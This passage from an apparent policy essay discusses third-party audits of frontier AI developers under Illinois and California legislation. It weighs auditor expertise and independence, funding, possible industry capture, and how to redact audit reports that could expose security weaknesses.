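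Expertise is also scarce, as it was at the FAA, which was short of engineers and delegated work to Boeing's employees. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence from developers. Illinois lets auditors hire outside specialists, so a mixed team could qualify. SB 813 also directs California to accept, where practicable, audits done to meet similar requirements elsewhere. This would reduce the work for qualified auditors, but one auditor's mistakes could then affect two states.

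Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. The computing credits for METR's investigation would equal 0.08% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, although staff would cost extra. A small non-profit evaluator may find that sum much harder to raise, which is one reason to worry about evaluators accepting free credits from the company they are investigating. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. It could raise those fees to pay the auditors from a central fund, which is how the researchers in Gujarat paid theirs.

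The industry's support for audits might also arouse suspicion. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan because those audits depend on groundwork that OpenAI did not spell out. California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. None of this proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence that developers moved the rules away from the public interest. The drafts of the California laws give mixed evidence. Legislators dropped the 12-month ban on jobs with audited companies, which helps developers recruit auditors, but they also dropped the legal presumption that would have protected developers in court.

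Secrecy is harder to resolve. A full audit report could reveal how to steal a model or get around its safeguards. Cooley also warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer vague reports even when there is no security risk. Illinois could keep dangerous details from the public but let a few cleared experts in the attorney general's office read the full report and judge whether each redaction protects the public or only the company.
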